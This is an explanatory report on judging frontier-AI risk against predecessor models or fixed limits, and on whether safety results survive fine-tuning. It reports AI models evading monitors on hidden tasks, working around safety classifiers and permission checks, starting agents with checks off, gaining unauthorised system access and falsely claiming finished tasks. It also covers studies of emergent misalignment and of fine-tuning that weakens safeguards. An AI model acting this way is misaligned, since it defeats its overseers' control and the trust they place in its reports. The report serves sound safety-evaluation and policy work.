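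In Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour, Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Opus 5 is the most recent of those three earlier models, while Mythos 5 is the previous model in the Mythos line, so either could count as the predecessor. To predict the effect of a release, an assessor should compare the new model with whichever model customers will switch from, which for some is Opus 5.

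The results also varied by type of behaviour. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often. A GAMAB-style judgement of the whole model could weigh these differences against each other, but only if people could agree on how much each should count.

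Anthropic compares safeguards as well as models. LinuxArena tests whether a model can complete a hidden task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5.1 performed 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview on this test, so it may be harder to oversee. But Anthropic had also moved to a stronger monitor. Mythos Preview went undetected in up to 15% of attempts against the old monitor. Mythos 5.1 went undetected by the new one in 22% of attempts when it answered without reasoning first and 13.9% when it reasoned. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 is not significantly more able to undermine oversight than Mythos Preview was at its release. That is plausible given the 13.9% figure, but 22% is almost 50% higher than 15%, and Anthropic doesn't say how large a difference would have been significant.

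### When the predecessor was never safe

A new model can be no riskier than its predecessor and still be unacceptable, if the predecessor was unacceptable too. Suppose the authorities tolerate at most a 1% chance of some harm, and the old model's risk is 3%, although nobody knows it. A new model with a risk of 2.9% passes the comparison, but its risk is almost three times the limit.

Developers can learn of a predecessor's faults long after they have started using it as a baseline. In August 2026, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real system in January. An earlier search through about 141,000 transcripts had missed the incident because it left out the transcripts that contained it. Anthropic didn't know about the incident when it compared Mythos Preview with previous models in April. The version involved may not be the one Anthropic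 released, but knowing about the incident could still have changed the company's view of the baseline.

The Code is most lenient on this point, since a model on the market before 10 July 2025 can be a safe reference model without going through the Code's full process. The drafters' explainer, published in *AI Act Documents*, gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models the chapter covers. All three came out before that date, and Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus while still unsure whether the model had crossed the company's own threshold.

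A practical argument for this leniency is that no model had completed the Code's process when the Code appeared, so without older models there would have been nothing to compare with at first. Developers also can't use a model as a baseline if they have reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. But they may lack such grounds only because nobody has looked hard enough. GPT-4o's sycophancy shows how easily a developer can miss a problem it has no test for.

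The railway method has a better rule, under which the reference system must still qualify for approval today. The Code could similarly require a developer to put an older reference model through current tests before relying on it. This would be relatively easy for the developer, which usually still has the weights. The argument that there are too few reference models also weakens as more models complete the full process.

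### Behaviour the predecessor never showed

A comparison with a predecessor is least useful for new behaviour. AISI concluded from the Astra tests that information about past incidents helps evaluators assess a model, but they also need to find failures that no previous model has shown. It called this an urgent and open technical question. GPT-5.5 completed no supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulations, so an evaluator who had chosen tests based on what GPT-5.5 did wrong might never have tested Sol or Astra for such attacks.

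AISI's later test on the simulated company network also produced a kind of behaviour that AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. The network had no planted route for an attacker to find, and the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools to break in. The conditions favoured the models, since their safeguards were off and no human defenders were watching.

In the same test, comparing only success rates would have missed a large change. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, both succeeded in every completed run, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours instead of 42.6 and cost $168 instead of $429. An attacker with a fixed budget could afford about two and a half times as many attempts. When a predecessor already has a perfect score, the developer needs a harder test or a different measure.

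Some new behaviour is too rare for any test before release to catch. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found a few cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it started other AI agents with their permission checks switched off. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. Even at a rate of 0.01%, a developer that ran 5,000 tests would have about a 61% chance of seeing no cases. If the earlier version never did this, both versions would probably have scored zero.

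## Judging against a fixed limit

An assessor can use a fixed limit to judge whether a system's risk is too high, whatever the risk was before. This matters more to the people exposed than whether the risk has risen, because a 3% chance of disaster is no more acceptable if it was also 3% last year. An assessor can also apply a limit to a system that has no predecessor, and to loss of control, which has no useful pre-AI baseline.

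At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Twenty-seven countries and the EU announced they would define such thresholds too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces work on these thresholds to international humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints, which are rules that no expected benefit can override.

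### How small increases accumulate

The main argument for a fixed limit is that small increases add up. If a developer releases ten models, each 10% riskier than the one before, and accepts each because 10% seems small, the tenth will be about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as risky as the model that preceded the first. This can happen even if every comparison is accurate. At one release every 39 days, the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, it would take about 13 months.

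A developer can also get a large increase past a comparison by splitting it across several releases. One release that raised risk by 60% would fail a 10% margin, but five successive releases that each raised it by just under 10% would all pass, and together they would raise risk by about 60%.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* argues against the post-AI baseline because each model may look only slightly riskier while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls the same problem across an industry "risk creep". Risk can build up much faster across an industry than within a single company. If ten companies in turn each add 10% to the existing total, it reaches about 2.6 times its starting level in one round of releases.

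Williams and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" effect, after the frog that supposedly fails to notice its water heating up. They are concerned about companies that lower their safeguards in response to competitors. Each company may reasonably judge that its own decision adds little risk, so the total risk can rise without anyone noticing, especially if no regulator is monitoring it.

The objection is strongest for open-weight models. A developer can withdraw a closed model by cutting off access, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so every open release permanently raises the baseline for the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley, calls it a "slippery slope" to approve each open release by comparing it with the developer's last one. The same researchers suggest that a 10% improvement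 on a single measure, such as accuracy, could be detectable without being significant. That is sensible for one release, but ten such improvements in a row would be significant, so evaluators would have to keep measuring from the same starting point.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) is more favourable to comparison. It treats an open model's added risk as minimal if the model only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get. It recommends the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, so the capability level that triggers this testing rises whenever a company releases a better closed model. The framework also accepts that a comparison at release can't determine how much harm the model will eventually cause.

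The accumulation argument assumes that assessors tolerate some worsening and that most changes go in the same direction. GAMAB tolerates no worsening, so successive railway systems should not become riskier, although a 5% worsening will still pass a test that can't detect it. The argument also doesn't show that the final risk is unacceptable, since 2.6 times a one-in-a-billion risk is still tiny. If the first model's risk is 0.5% and the most anyone should tolerate is 1%, the eighth release after it is the first to exceed that limit, but the comparisons alone can't identify that release.

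### Medical devices and their predecessors

American medical device regulation has a long record of judging products by comparison with earlier ones. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer can sell a new device if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, and some of these chains go back to devices sold before 1976, when the law that created this route took effect.

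*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) traced the chains of earlier devices behind AI devices. More than a third of the AI devices had an immediate predecessor that contained no AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain, which the researchers regard as a safety concern. But they found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI. The small number of recalls is weak evidence of safety, because a hospital may never trace a missed tumour to the software.

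An artificial hip provides clearer evidence of harm. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the DePuy ASR XL's ancestry back more than five decades. The FDA had cleared this hip without a clinical trial, and its ancestors included designs that surgeons had abandoned because they failed too often. DePuy recalled it in 2010 after an unusually high number of patients needed a second operation.

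Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, compared devices that had undergone the most serious class of recall with similar devices that had not. The recalled devices were about six times as likely to have a predicate that had also undergone such a recall.

These studies show that a device's function can drift along a chain of comparisons, and that faulty devices tend to have faulty predecessors. None of them measured the risk at each step, so they don't show it growing in small increments as it does in the ten-release example. The hip may be a better example of a predecessor that was never safe. In 2011, the Institute of Medicine advised the FDA to replace the 510(k) route because equivalence to an earlier device doesn't establish that a new one is safe. It did not claim that devices cleared this way were generally unsafe.

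### The nuclear benchmark

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. Core damage means the fuel overheats enough to break down. The benchmark guides the commission's decisions but is not a legal limit.

No single reactor runs long enough to test this directly, so engineers calculate the frequency from smaller events. They list what could start an accident, work out which safety systems would then have to fail, multiply the probabilities along each sequence and add up the results. In an invented example, a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators fail to start 1 time in 100, and staff then fail to restore cooling in time 1 time in 10. This sequence damages the core once in 20,000 years, which alone accounts for half of the benchmark frequency.

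The United States has roughly 95 operating reactors, so a fleet exactly at the benchmark would have about one such accident a century. Doubling the fleet would double the number of accidents even though every reactor still met the benchmark. A limit on each AI model has the same weakness. If a regulator allows each model a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, 20 independent models at that limit have a combined yearly chance of about 2%. A government that wants to limit the total risk has to divide the allowed total among developers or tighten the limit on each model as the number of models grows.

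As a related adjustment, Koessler and colleagues recommend setting a stricter limit when an assessment covers fewer scenarios or a shorter period. A company that has examined only two ways its model could cause mass deaths should not let those two account for all the risk the limit allows.

### Setting a limit for AI

AI companies can't yet calculate risk the way reactor engineers do, so Koessler and colleagues propose using risk limits indirectly for now. A company would decide how much risk is tolerable, use a model of the harm to estimate the capability at which its AI would exceed that level, and then test for that capability.

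In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to turn this into a minimum standard for all companies. They estimate the expected harm that AI adds, much as SaferAI does, and then adjust it by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers. Restricted access lowers it, and open weights can raise it above 1 because people can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

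For example, if the limit is $1 billion and a model adds $800 million a year in expected cyber damage when anyone can use it online, the model passes. If restricting access multiplies that damage by 0.4, the total falls to $320 million. If publishing the weights multiplies it by 2, the total rises to $1.6 billion and the model fails. These figures are invented, but California and New York also use $1 billion in their legal definitions of catastrophic AI risk, which cover risks that could contribute to that much damage or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

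Anterola and colleagues could carry out the full calculation for cyberattacks, though the inputs are their own illustrative guesses and they don't intend it to decide releases. They concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support any number. They did not estimate harm from AI that automates AI research, and instead proposed a threshold based on whether a model speeds up AI progress beyond its existing trend.

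Companies' own thresholds are hard to compare because they measure different things. Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks and Google DeepMind's threshold cover roughly the same harm. But OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model gives enough help for "additional expected harm at severe scale", so a model could cross the first without crossing the second.

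A capability threshold can also stay fixed while the risk it represents changes. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper and twice as many people attempt to make a pathogen, a model that just meets the threshold may contribute to twice as much harm. Better defences could reduce that harm. The Frontier Model Forum objects to standards fixed at a historical date partly because threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. Such changes are a good reason to update a capability threshold, but not to change how much harm is tolerable.

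The Berkeley researchers recommend a margin of safety. If a company would consider expert-level ability dangerous, they suggest setting the threshold about halfway to that level, particularly for models with open weights. They also want companies to apply some thresholds without counting safeguards, because as of February 2025, when they wrote, users could easily get around almost all of them.

### Baselines hidden inside limits

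Many apparently fixed limits contain a comparison.

| Limit | Baseline inside it |
|---|---|
| Berkeley recommendation on weapons of mass destruction | Internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals |
| Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks | A world without generative AI |
| Anterola and colleagues' threshold for automated AI research | The existing rate of AI progress |
| American safety goals for nuclear power | Other risks of accidental death and cancer |

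OpenAI's biological threshold, which compares a model with the tools available in 2021, belongs in the same group. The Berkeley researchers make the strongest case for treating some risks as intolerable in themselves, yet a model crosses their threshold for weapons when it is "substantially more useful" than existing sources. Even the nuclear benchmark partly derives from a comparison. In 1986, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death from other causes, with a similar goal for cancer. The commission uses core damage as a stand-in for deaths because it is easier to calculate.

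A limit with a hidden baseline can still prevent risk from accumulating across releases. Risk accumulates because the baseline moves, so capping the increase over a fixed baseline also prevents it. For example, if novices succeed 5% of the time with the tools of a given year, a rule that no model may raise that rate by more than 3 percentage points is equivalent to a limit of 8%, however many models are released.

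The baseline has to stay fixed. The Berkeley recommendation gives no date for the internet archives and scientific literature in its baseline, so its threshold will rise if AI-written material makes those sources more useful to someone planning an attack. The threshold for AI research could also drift. If developers keep recalculating the trend to include the latest models, a steady acceleration will come to look normal.

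### When nobody knows the probability

A limit is useless if assessors can't tell which side of it a system is on. Reactor engineers can test pumps and valves thousands of times, but assessors have no comparable data on AI systems escaping control. The Frontier Model Forum notes that numerical estimates of AI risk, where they exist, often come from consulting experts rather than from historical data. If experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe somewhere between 0.01% and 2%, assessors can't tell whether the system exceeds a limit of 0.1%. Some critics think such estimates are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them against.

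*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues for estimating the total anyway. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superhuman AI to end in disaster given current knowledge. They reviewed five companies' frameworks, the latest from March 2025, and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards. They think good engineering requires a number, even if it is a guess, and that people should revise it as they learn more. They point to NASA, which often publishes both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop.

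Collman and colleagues also object to adding up only the risks that a company has identified. Anthropic's framework at the time left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand it well enough. They argue that Anthropic could have justified this with an estimate of the risk from persuasion, but not with a lack of understanding. A total that includes an allowance for unknown dangers is harder to defend than one that counts only known dangers, but leaving the unknown ones out amounts to assuming they pose no risk.

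The argument for publishing a guess is convincing, because critics can examine a published number but not a company's private belief that the risk is low. A guess is less clearly useful for enforcing a limit, because a company with a product to release has an incentive to guess low, and one year's experience is too little to check an estimate of one in a thousand.

An assessor can reduce this problem by deciding in advance how uncertainty will affect the verdict. The Berkeley researchers describe two possible rules. The first requires the average estimate of uplift to be below the threshold, and the second requires the upper end of its confidence interval to be below it. In the Cambridge laboratory trial, AI was estimated to multiply novices' chance of success by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the limit were a doubling, the models would pass under the first rule and fail under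 the second.

Under the first rule, a developer can sometimes benefit from a vague result. The second rule encourages developers to run larger studies, since these have narrower intervals, but it may block harmless models where large studies are impractical. No feasible study would narrow the interval for the risk of human extinction, so a developer would have to argue from how the system works and what it can't do.

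Collman and colleagues would stop work whose risk exceeds its expected benefits, so a large enough benefit could justify a large risk. The Berkeley researchers reject this trade for intolerable risks but would let regulators weigh benefits against lower risks. This disagreement is about what risks society may accept in return for progress, so better probability estimates would not settle it.

### Whether a difference is easier to estimate

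Supporters of comparing risk with a baseline, such as Chen and colleagues with MARIA, can reply that it avoids most of these difficulties. But this advantage is largest when the assessor only wants to know whether risk has risen. To estimate how much it has risen, the assessor also needs the number of attempts and the damage from each success, which are among the hardest quantities in an absolute estimate. A company that promises not to increase severe harm "meaningfully" therefore needs most of the same information as one that promises to stay below a limit.

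Assessors know some of these quantities poorly, such as the damage from cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The damage reported to the FBI in 2024 was $16.6 billion. An extra $1 billion is 0.2% of the central estimate, so nobody could detect it by comparing estimates of total damage before and after a model's release. An assessor would have to estimate the additional attacks directly, which would mean guessing how many criminals would use the model and how much they would steal.

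Comparison still has an advantage because shared errors cancel out in a ratio, as with the test that caught only half of each version's failures. This makes it good at detecting increases in risk, but the assessor won't know whether a 10% increase means one death or a thousand.

### Combining a limit with a comparison

A fixed limit can miss a large increase in risk. If the limit is 1%, the risk can rise from 0.02% to 0.9% in one release without breaching it, even though a 45-fold increase suggests that something important has changed. Comparing each release with the previous one would catch this increase but miss a slow accumulation of smaller ones, which the limit would catch.

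When a power company wants to change a nuclear plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers both the increase in the yearly chance of core damage and the total yearly chance, following its guidance in Regulatory Guide 1.174.

| Increase from the change, per reactor-year | How the commission treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it even if nobody has calculated the total |
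| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below about 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

A hundred changes that each added one in a million to the risk would add up to the whole benchmark, so the guidance also tells companies to track the cumulative effect of their changes. If there are signs that the total risk is already well above the benchmark, the priority becomes reducing that risk.

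An AI developer could use a similar rule. In a hypothetical example, novices succeed 5% of the time with pre-AI tools, and no release may raise that rate by more than half a percentage point over its predecessor or more than 2 points over the pre-AI baseline. The first four releases could each add half a point. A fifth that did the same would stay within the limit for a single release, but the total increase would reach 2.5 points, so the developer would have to add safeguards or withhold the release.

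Some AI policies have combined a fixed limit with a comparison, but in a way that lets the comparison weaken the limit. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic in 2025 used a fixed 2023 baseline to judge a model's risk before safeguards, but a clause about competitors allowed it to reduce the safeguards that this judgment required. The forum suggests that developers could promise to keep their standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline. This would stop any one company from falling behind the rest, but standards could still decline across the whole industry.

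Lee and colleagues also used both kinds of argument for their AI tender reviewer, relying mainly on the comparison and using the fixed limit as support. This caused no difficulty because the two agreed. But the limit is most needed when they disagree, as with the fifth release in the example, and it can prevent risk from accumulating only if it overrules a favourable comparison.

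## Whether an original model's test results hold after fine-tuning

Limits and comparisons both rely on test results, which describe the model the testers ran. Many people use a fine-tuned version instead. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, and companies use it to teach a general model their own subject, style or task. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its discharge letters. The fine-tuned model keeps most of what the original learned, but its weights have changed, so someone has to decide whether the original's safety test results still apply.

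A developer could treat the tuned model as a version of the original, covered by the original's tests, or as a new, untested system. The case for relying on the old tests is largely practical. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that is too many for each to get the testing that a flagship model gets. But experiments since 2023 show that training a model on a narrow task often changes its other behavior too, even though it seems natural to expect that training on discharge letters will change little except how the model writes them.

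### Harmless data and weaker safeguards

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on widely used datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model the same 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

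| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The untuned GPT-3.5 Turbo has two scores because each dataset comes with its own standing instructions to the model. Qi and colleagues kept these instructions the same before and after tuning, so they did not cause the increases. Protections against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so a quick retest on other subjects could miss much of the loss.

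Those models are now old, but Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) got similar results with newer ones in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They made 150 tuned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from two small open models. Tuning on the same kind of ordinary data substantially increased the share of unsafe requests the models fulfilled.

They also repeated each training run, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, one run could produce a model that fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests and another a model that fulfilled 82%. So a developer can't assume that test results for one tuned model will hold for another trained on the same data. Scores also varied more when the researchers repeated the test on a tuned model than on an original, so an error margin calculated for the original will be too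 narrow for the tuned one.

To find out why safeguards weaken, Fraser and colleagues had a model answer the training questions itself and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Harmfulness rose far less than with human-written answers, and in one case it fell at first. The increase in harmfulness therefore seems to come mainly from material that is new to the model rather than from training itself.

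Some of the measured change may not reflect a change in safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that tuned models can give incoherent answers to safety questions, and that automated judges score such answers unreliably. The apparent effect of tuning could change with the choice of benchmark or judge.

### Emergent misalignment and its control models

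In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for showing interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions that they had registered in advance.

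Betley and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it misaligned depends on the models they used for comparison. Comparing the tuned model with the untuned GPT-4o shows whether its behaviour changed. A control model tuned on secure code shows whether any coding data would have had the same effect, and they saw no misalignment in that model. Another control, tuned on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes, also seemed unaffected, which suggested that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than its flaws.

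The measured increase in risk can differ greatly between these comparisons. In a hypothetical example, the untuned model gives misaligned answers 1% of the time, the secure-code model 3% and the insecure-code model 20%. The flaws in the code then account for 17 of the 19 percentage points by which the rate rises from the untuned model to the insecure-code model. Schreiber and Goldstein define emergent misalignment by comparison with the secure-code model, which makes sense for finding its cause. But a company about to release a tuned model should compare it with the untuned original, because its customers will face the whole increase. Even the secure-code model gives misaligned answers three times as often as the original, though none of that increase counts as emergent misalignment.

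Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance had the same effect, but tuning it on correct advice about those subjects did not. They also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it scored 7% for misalignment before any tuning. If they had tested it only after tuning, they might have attributed those 7 points to the bad advice.

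Later studies disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models they tried became misaligned in both training runs, and 3 more did so in one run. The two models that became misaligned in both runs each had more than 200 billion parameters, so tests on a small model may not predict what happens to a large one. Misalignment also appeared late in training, after the models had learned an average of 93% of the task, so a developer that tests only an early checkpoint could miss it. Models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more. This may only reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning, but it means that a good score for the original model gives little assurance that the fine-tuned model will be aligned.

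*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. When a few good examples appeared to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, the researchers found that differences in answer length explained most of the recovery.

The broadest comparison is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and compared every tuned model with its own original on eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls barely changed. They measured each shift as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

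shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the worst possible rate. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. This measure can make a rise look larger than it is when the original model already behaves badly. Deception rates were between 46% and 70% before fine-tuning, so the shift of 0.425 for Gemma-4-31B is a rise of only about 13 to 23 percentage points.

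Both extremes are hard to interpret. The tuning method applied to only part of Qwen's unusual architecture, so another method might have changed the model more. Ministral lost almost 7 points on general capability tests, so part of its apparent misalignment may be a loss of competence.

### When a retest finds nothing

Retesting a tuned model doesn't help if the test is too narrow. Domingues and colleagues also gave their models the eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked. The models tuned on insecure code averaged 0.00 for misalignment on these questions, but shifted by 0.18 in discrimination on the longer test.

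Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found misalignment that the standard questions mostly miss, which is a more worrying failure. They tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but 25% were when the prompts shared features with the training data. They also repeated the 2025 control experiment, which used insecure code requested for teaching, with GPT-4.1. The control had seemed free of misalignment, but they found the same hidden misalignment there.

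Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment could still appear in contexts resembling the original training even after tuning on 10,000 good examples, although Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 removed it completely. A developer therefore needs to repeat the original model's tests and add tests that resemble its own training data. This will be much harder for an outside tester who doesn't know what that data was.

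### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't test every version that other people will make, but it can try to make the most dangerous one itself. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned private versions to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and cyberattacks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

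OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions that needed different baselines. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the High level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

| Baseline | Result | Contribution to the decision |
|---|---|---|
| o3, OpenAI's closed model, rated below High | Tuned gpt-oss was one point better on one biology test and no better on OpenAI's other tests | Evidence that tuning did not take gpt-oss to High |
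| DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all open | Tuned gpt-oss was generally the best at biology, but untuned gpt-oss had a near equal on most tests | Evidence that the release would add little |
| Human experts in biology | Tuned gpt-oss was worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols | Evidence that it still lacked an important skill |

OpenAI used o3 as a stand-in for a fixed limit. Because o3 was below the High threshold and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was no better overall, the fine-tuned model should be below High too. This reasoning would fail if OpenAI had underrated o3 or if the tests had missed a dangerous skill in gpt-oss. Comparing gpt-oss only with other open models would not have been enough, because it could match them and still be High if they were High as well. Comparing it with o3 could not show how much the release would add, because people can download and tune gpt-oss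 but could not download o3.

OpenAI did not fine-tune its rivals' models for harm, and Wallace and colleagues accept that they therefore underestimated the worst those models could do. The underestimate probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, and so favored caution in deciding whether to release it.

The original model's test results predicted the fine-tuned version's results poorly in biology but well in cybersecurity. On long questions about biological threats, the original scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts. The original never refused on the cybersecurity tests, and fine-tuning barely improved its scores. Neither version could break into the simulated networks without hints. Fine-tuning can therefore raise a low score caused by refusals, but it is less likely to raise one caused by a lack of skill.

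But that result may not last, because OpenAI used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and people who have the weights can keep trying with better methods. Wallace and colleagues share the concern that small increases can add up over a series of open releases. Their study covers deliberate misuse in two fields, but not the accidental weakening that Qi and colleagues found.

### Who becomes responsible under EU law

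The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes its provider, with legal duties of its own, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The law firm Freshfields describes this threshold as a stand-in for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

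According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, unless the model poses systemic risk, in which case the provider must meet all the systemic-risk duties. The threshold does not apply to the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that any further tuning by that provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model.

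High-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, come under a different rule about "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this under the AI Act as a type of change made after a system goes on the market or into service. The change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment and it affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The Commission's *Recital 128* page explains that changing a system's intended purpose also makes it a new system that needs a new assessment. Systems that keep learning in use are exempt if the provider determined and assessed the changes in advance. According to the Commission's *Article 25* page, another company that makes a substantial modification becomes the system's provider.

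Suppose a bank buys a recruitment system and tunes it on its own past hiring decisions. If the seller planned for this in its assessment and the system's purpose stays the same, the modification is not substantial. Otherwise, the bank has to find out whether tuning affected the system's compliance, for example by making it less accurate. This will often require testing, so the bank may have to do much of a new assessment before it knows whether the law requires one. The one-third rule avoids this problem because a company can apply it before tuning.

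### Whether compute tracks the change in risk

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion words, and a customer then fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples of 500 words each. Training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so the customer uses about one three-millionth of the original compute, which is about a millionth of the EU threshold for becoming a new provider. Betley and colleagues also used 6,000 examples, so fine-tuning far below that threshold can still change a model's behaviour badly.

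Controlled experiments give the best evidence that compute is a poor measure of this change. Models tuned on insecure code get about the same amount of training as models tuned on secure code but behave very differently. Fraser and colleagues tuned models on two sets of answers to the same questions, and one set did far more damage than the other. OpenAI's cybersecurity tuning was much more intensive than an ordinary customer's, yet it hardly changed the scores.

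Compute may be a better guide to new capabilities, since a model usually needs a lot of training to learn difficult skills. Companies can also calculate compute in advance, and regulators can check it without first agreeing on a benchmark. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that businesses making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened". The compute rule is a reasonable way to decide who takes on a provider's duties, but companies may mistake it for a sign that the original model's safety results still apply. The EU Code's test for a safe reference model is closer to what these experiments measured, because it covers changes in propensities and safeguards.

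### What would show when a retest is needed

Researchers could settle much of this dispute by trying to predict which tuned models will fail. They would collect many pairs of original and tuned models of the kinds companies make. For each pair, they would record what a developer knows before any retest, such as the content and amount of the training data, the tuning method and how often the original model refuses. They could then retest every tuned model to see which of these facts predict a loss of safety larger than a margin set in advance.

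Each pair would need several training runs, because chance alone can make a large difference. Existing studies only partly meet this need. Domingues and colleagues tested 104 combinations of model and dataset but trained each only once. Fraser and colleagues repeated each run five times but focused on two small models.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations (the values it computes internally) on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. If this also works for ordinary commercial fine-tuning, developers could use it to choose which models to retest first.

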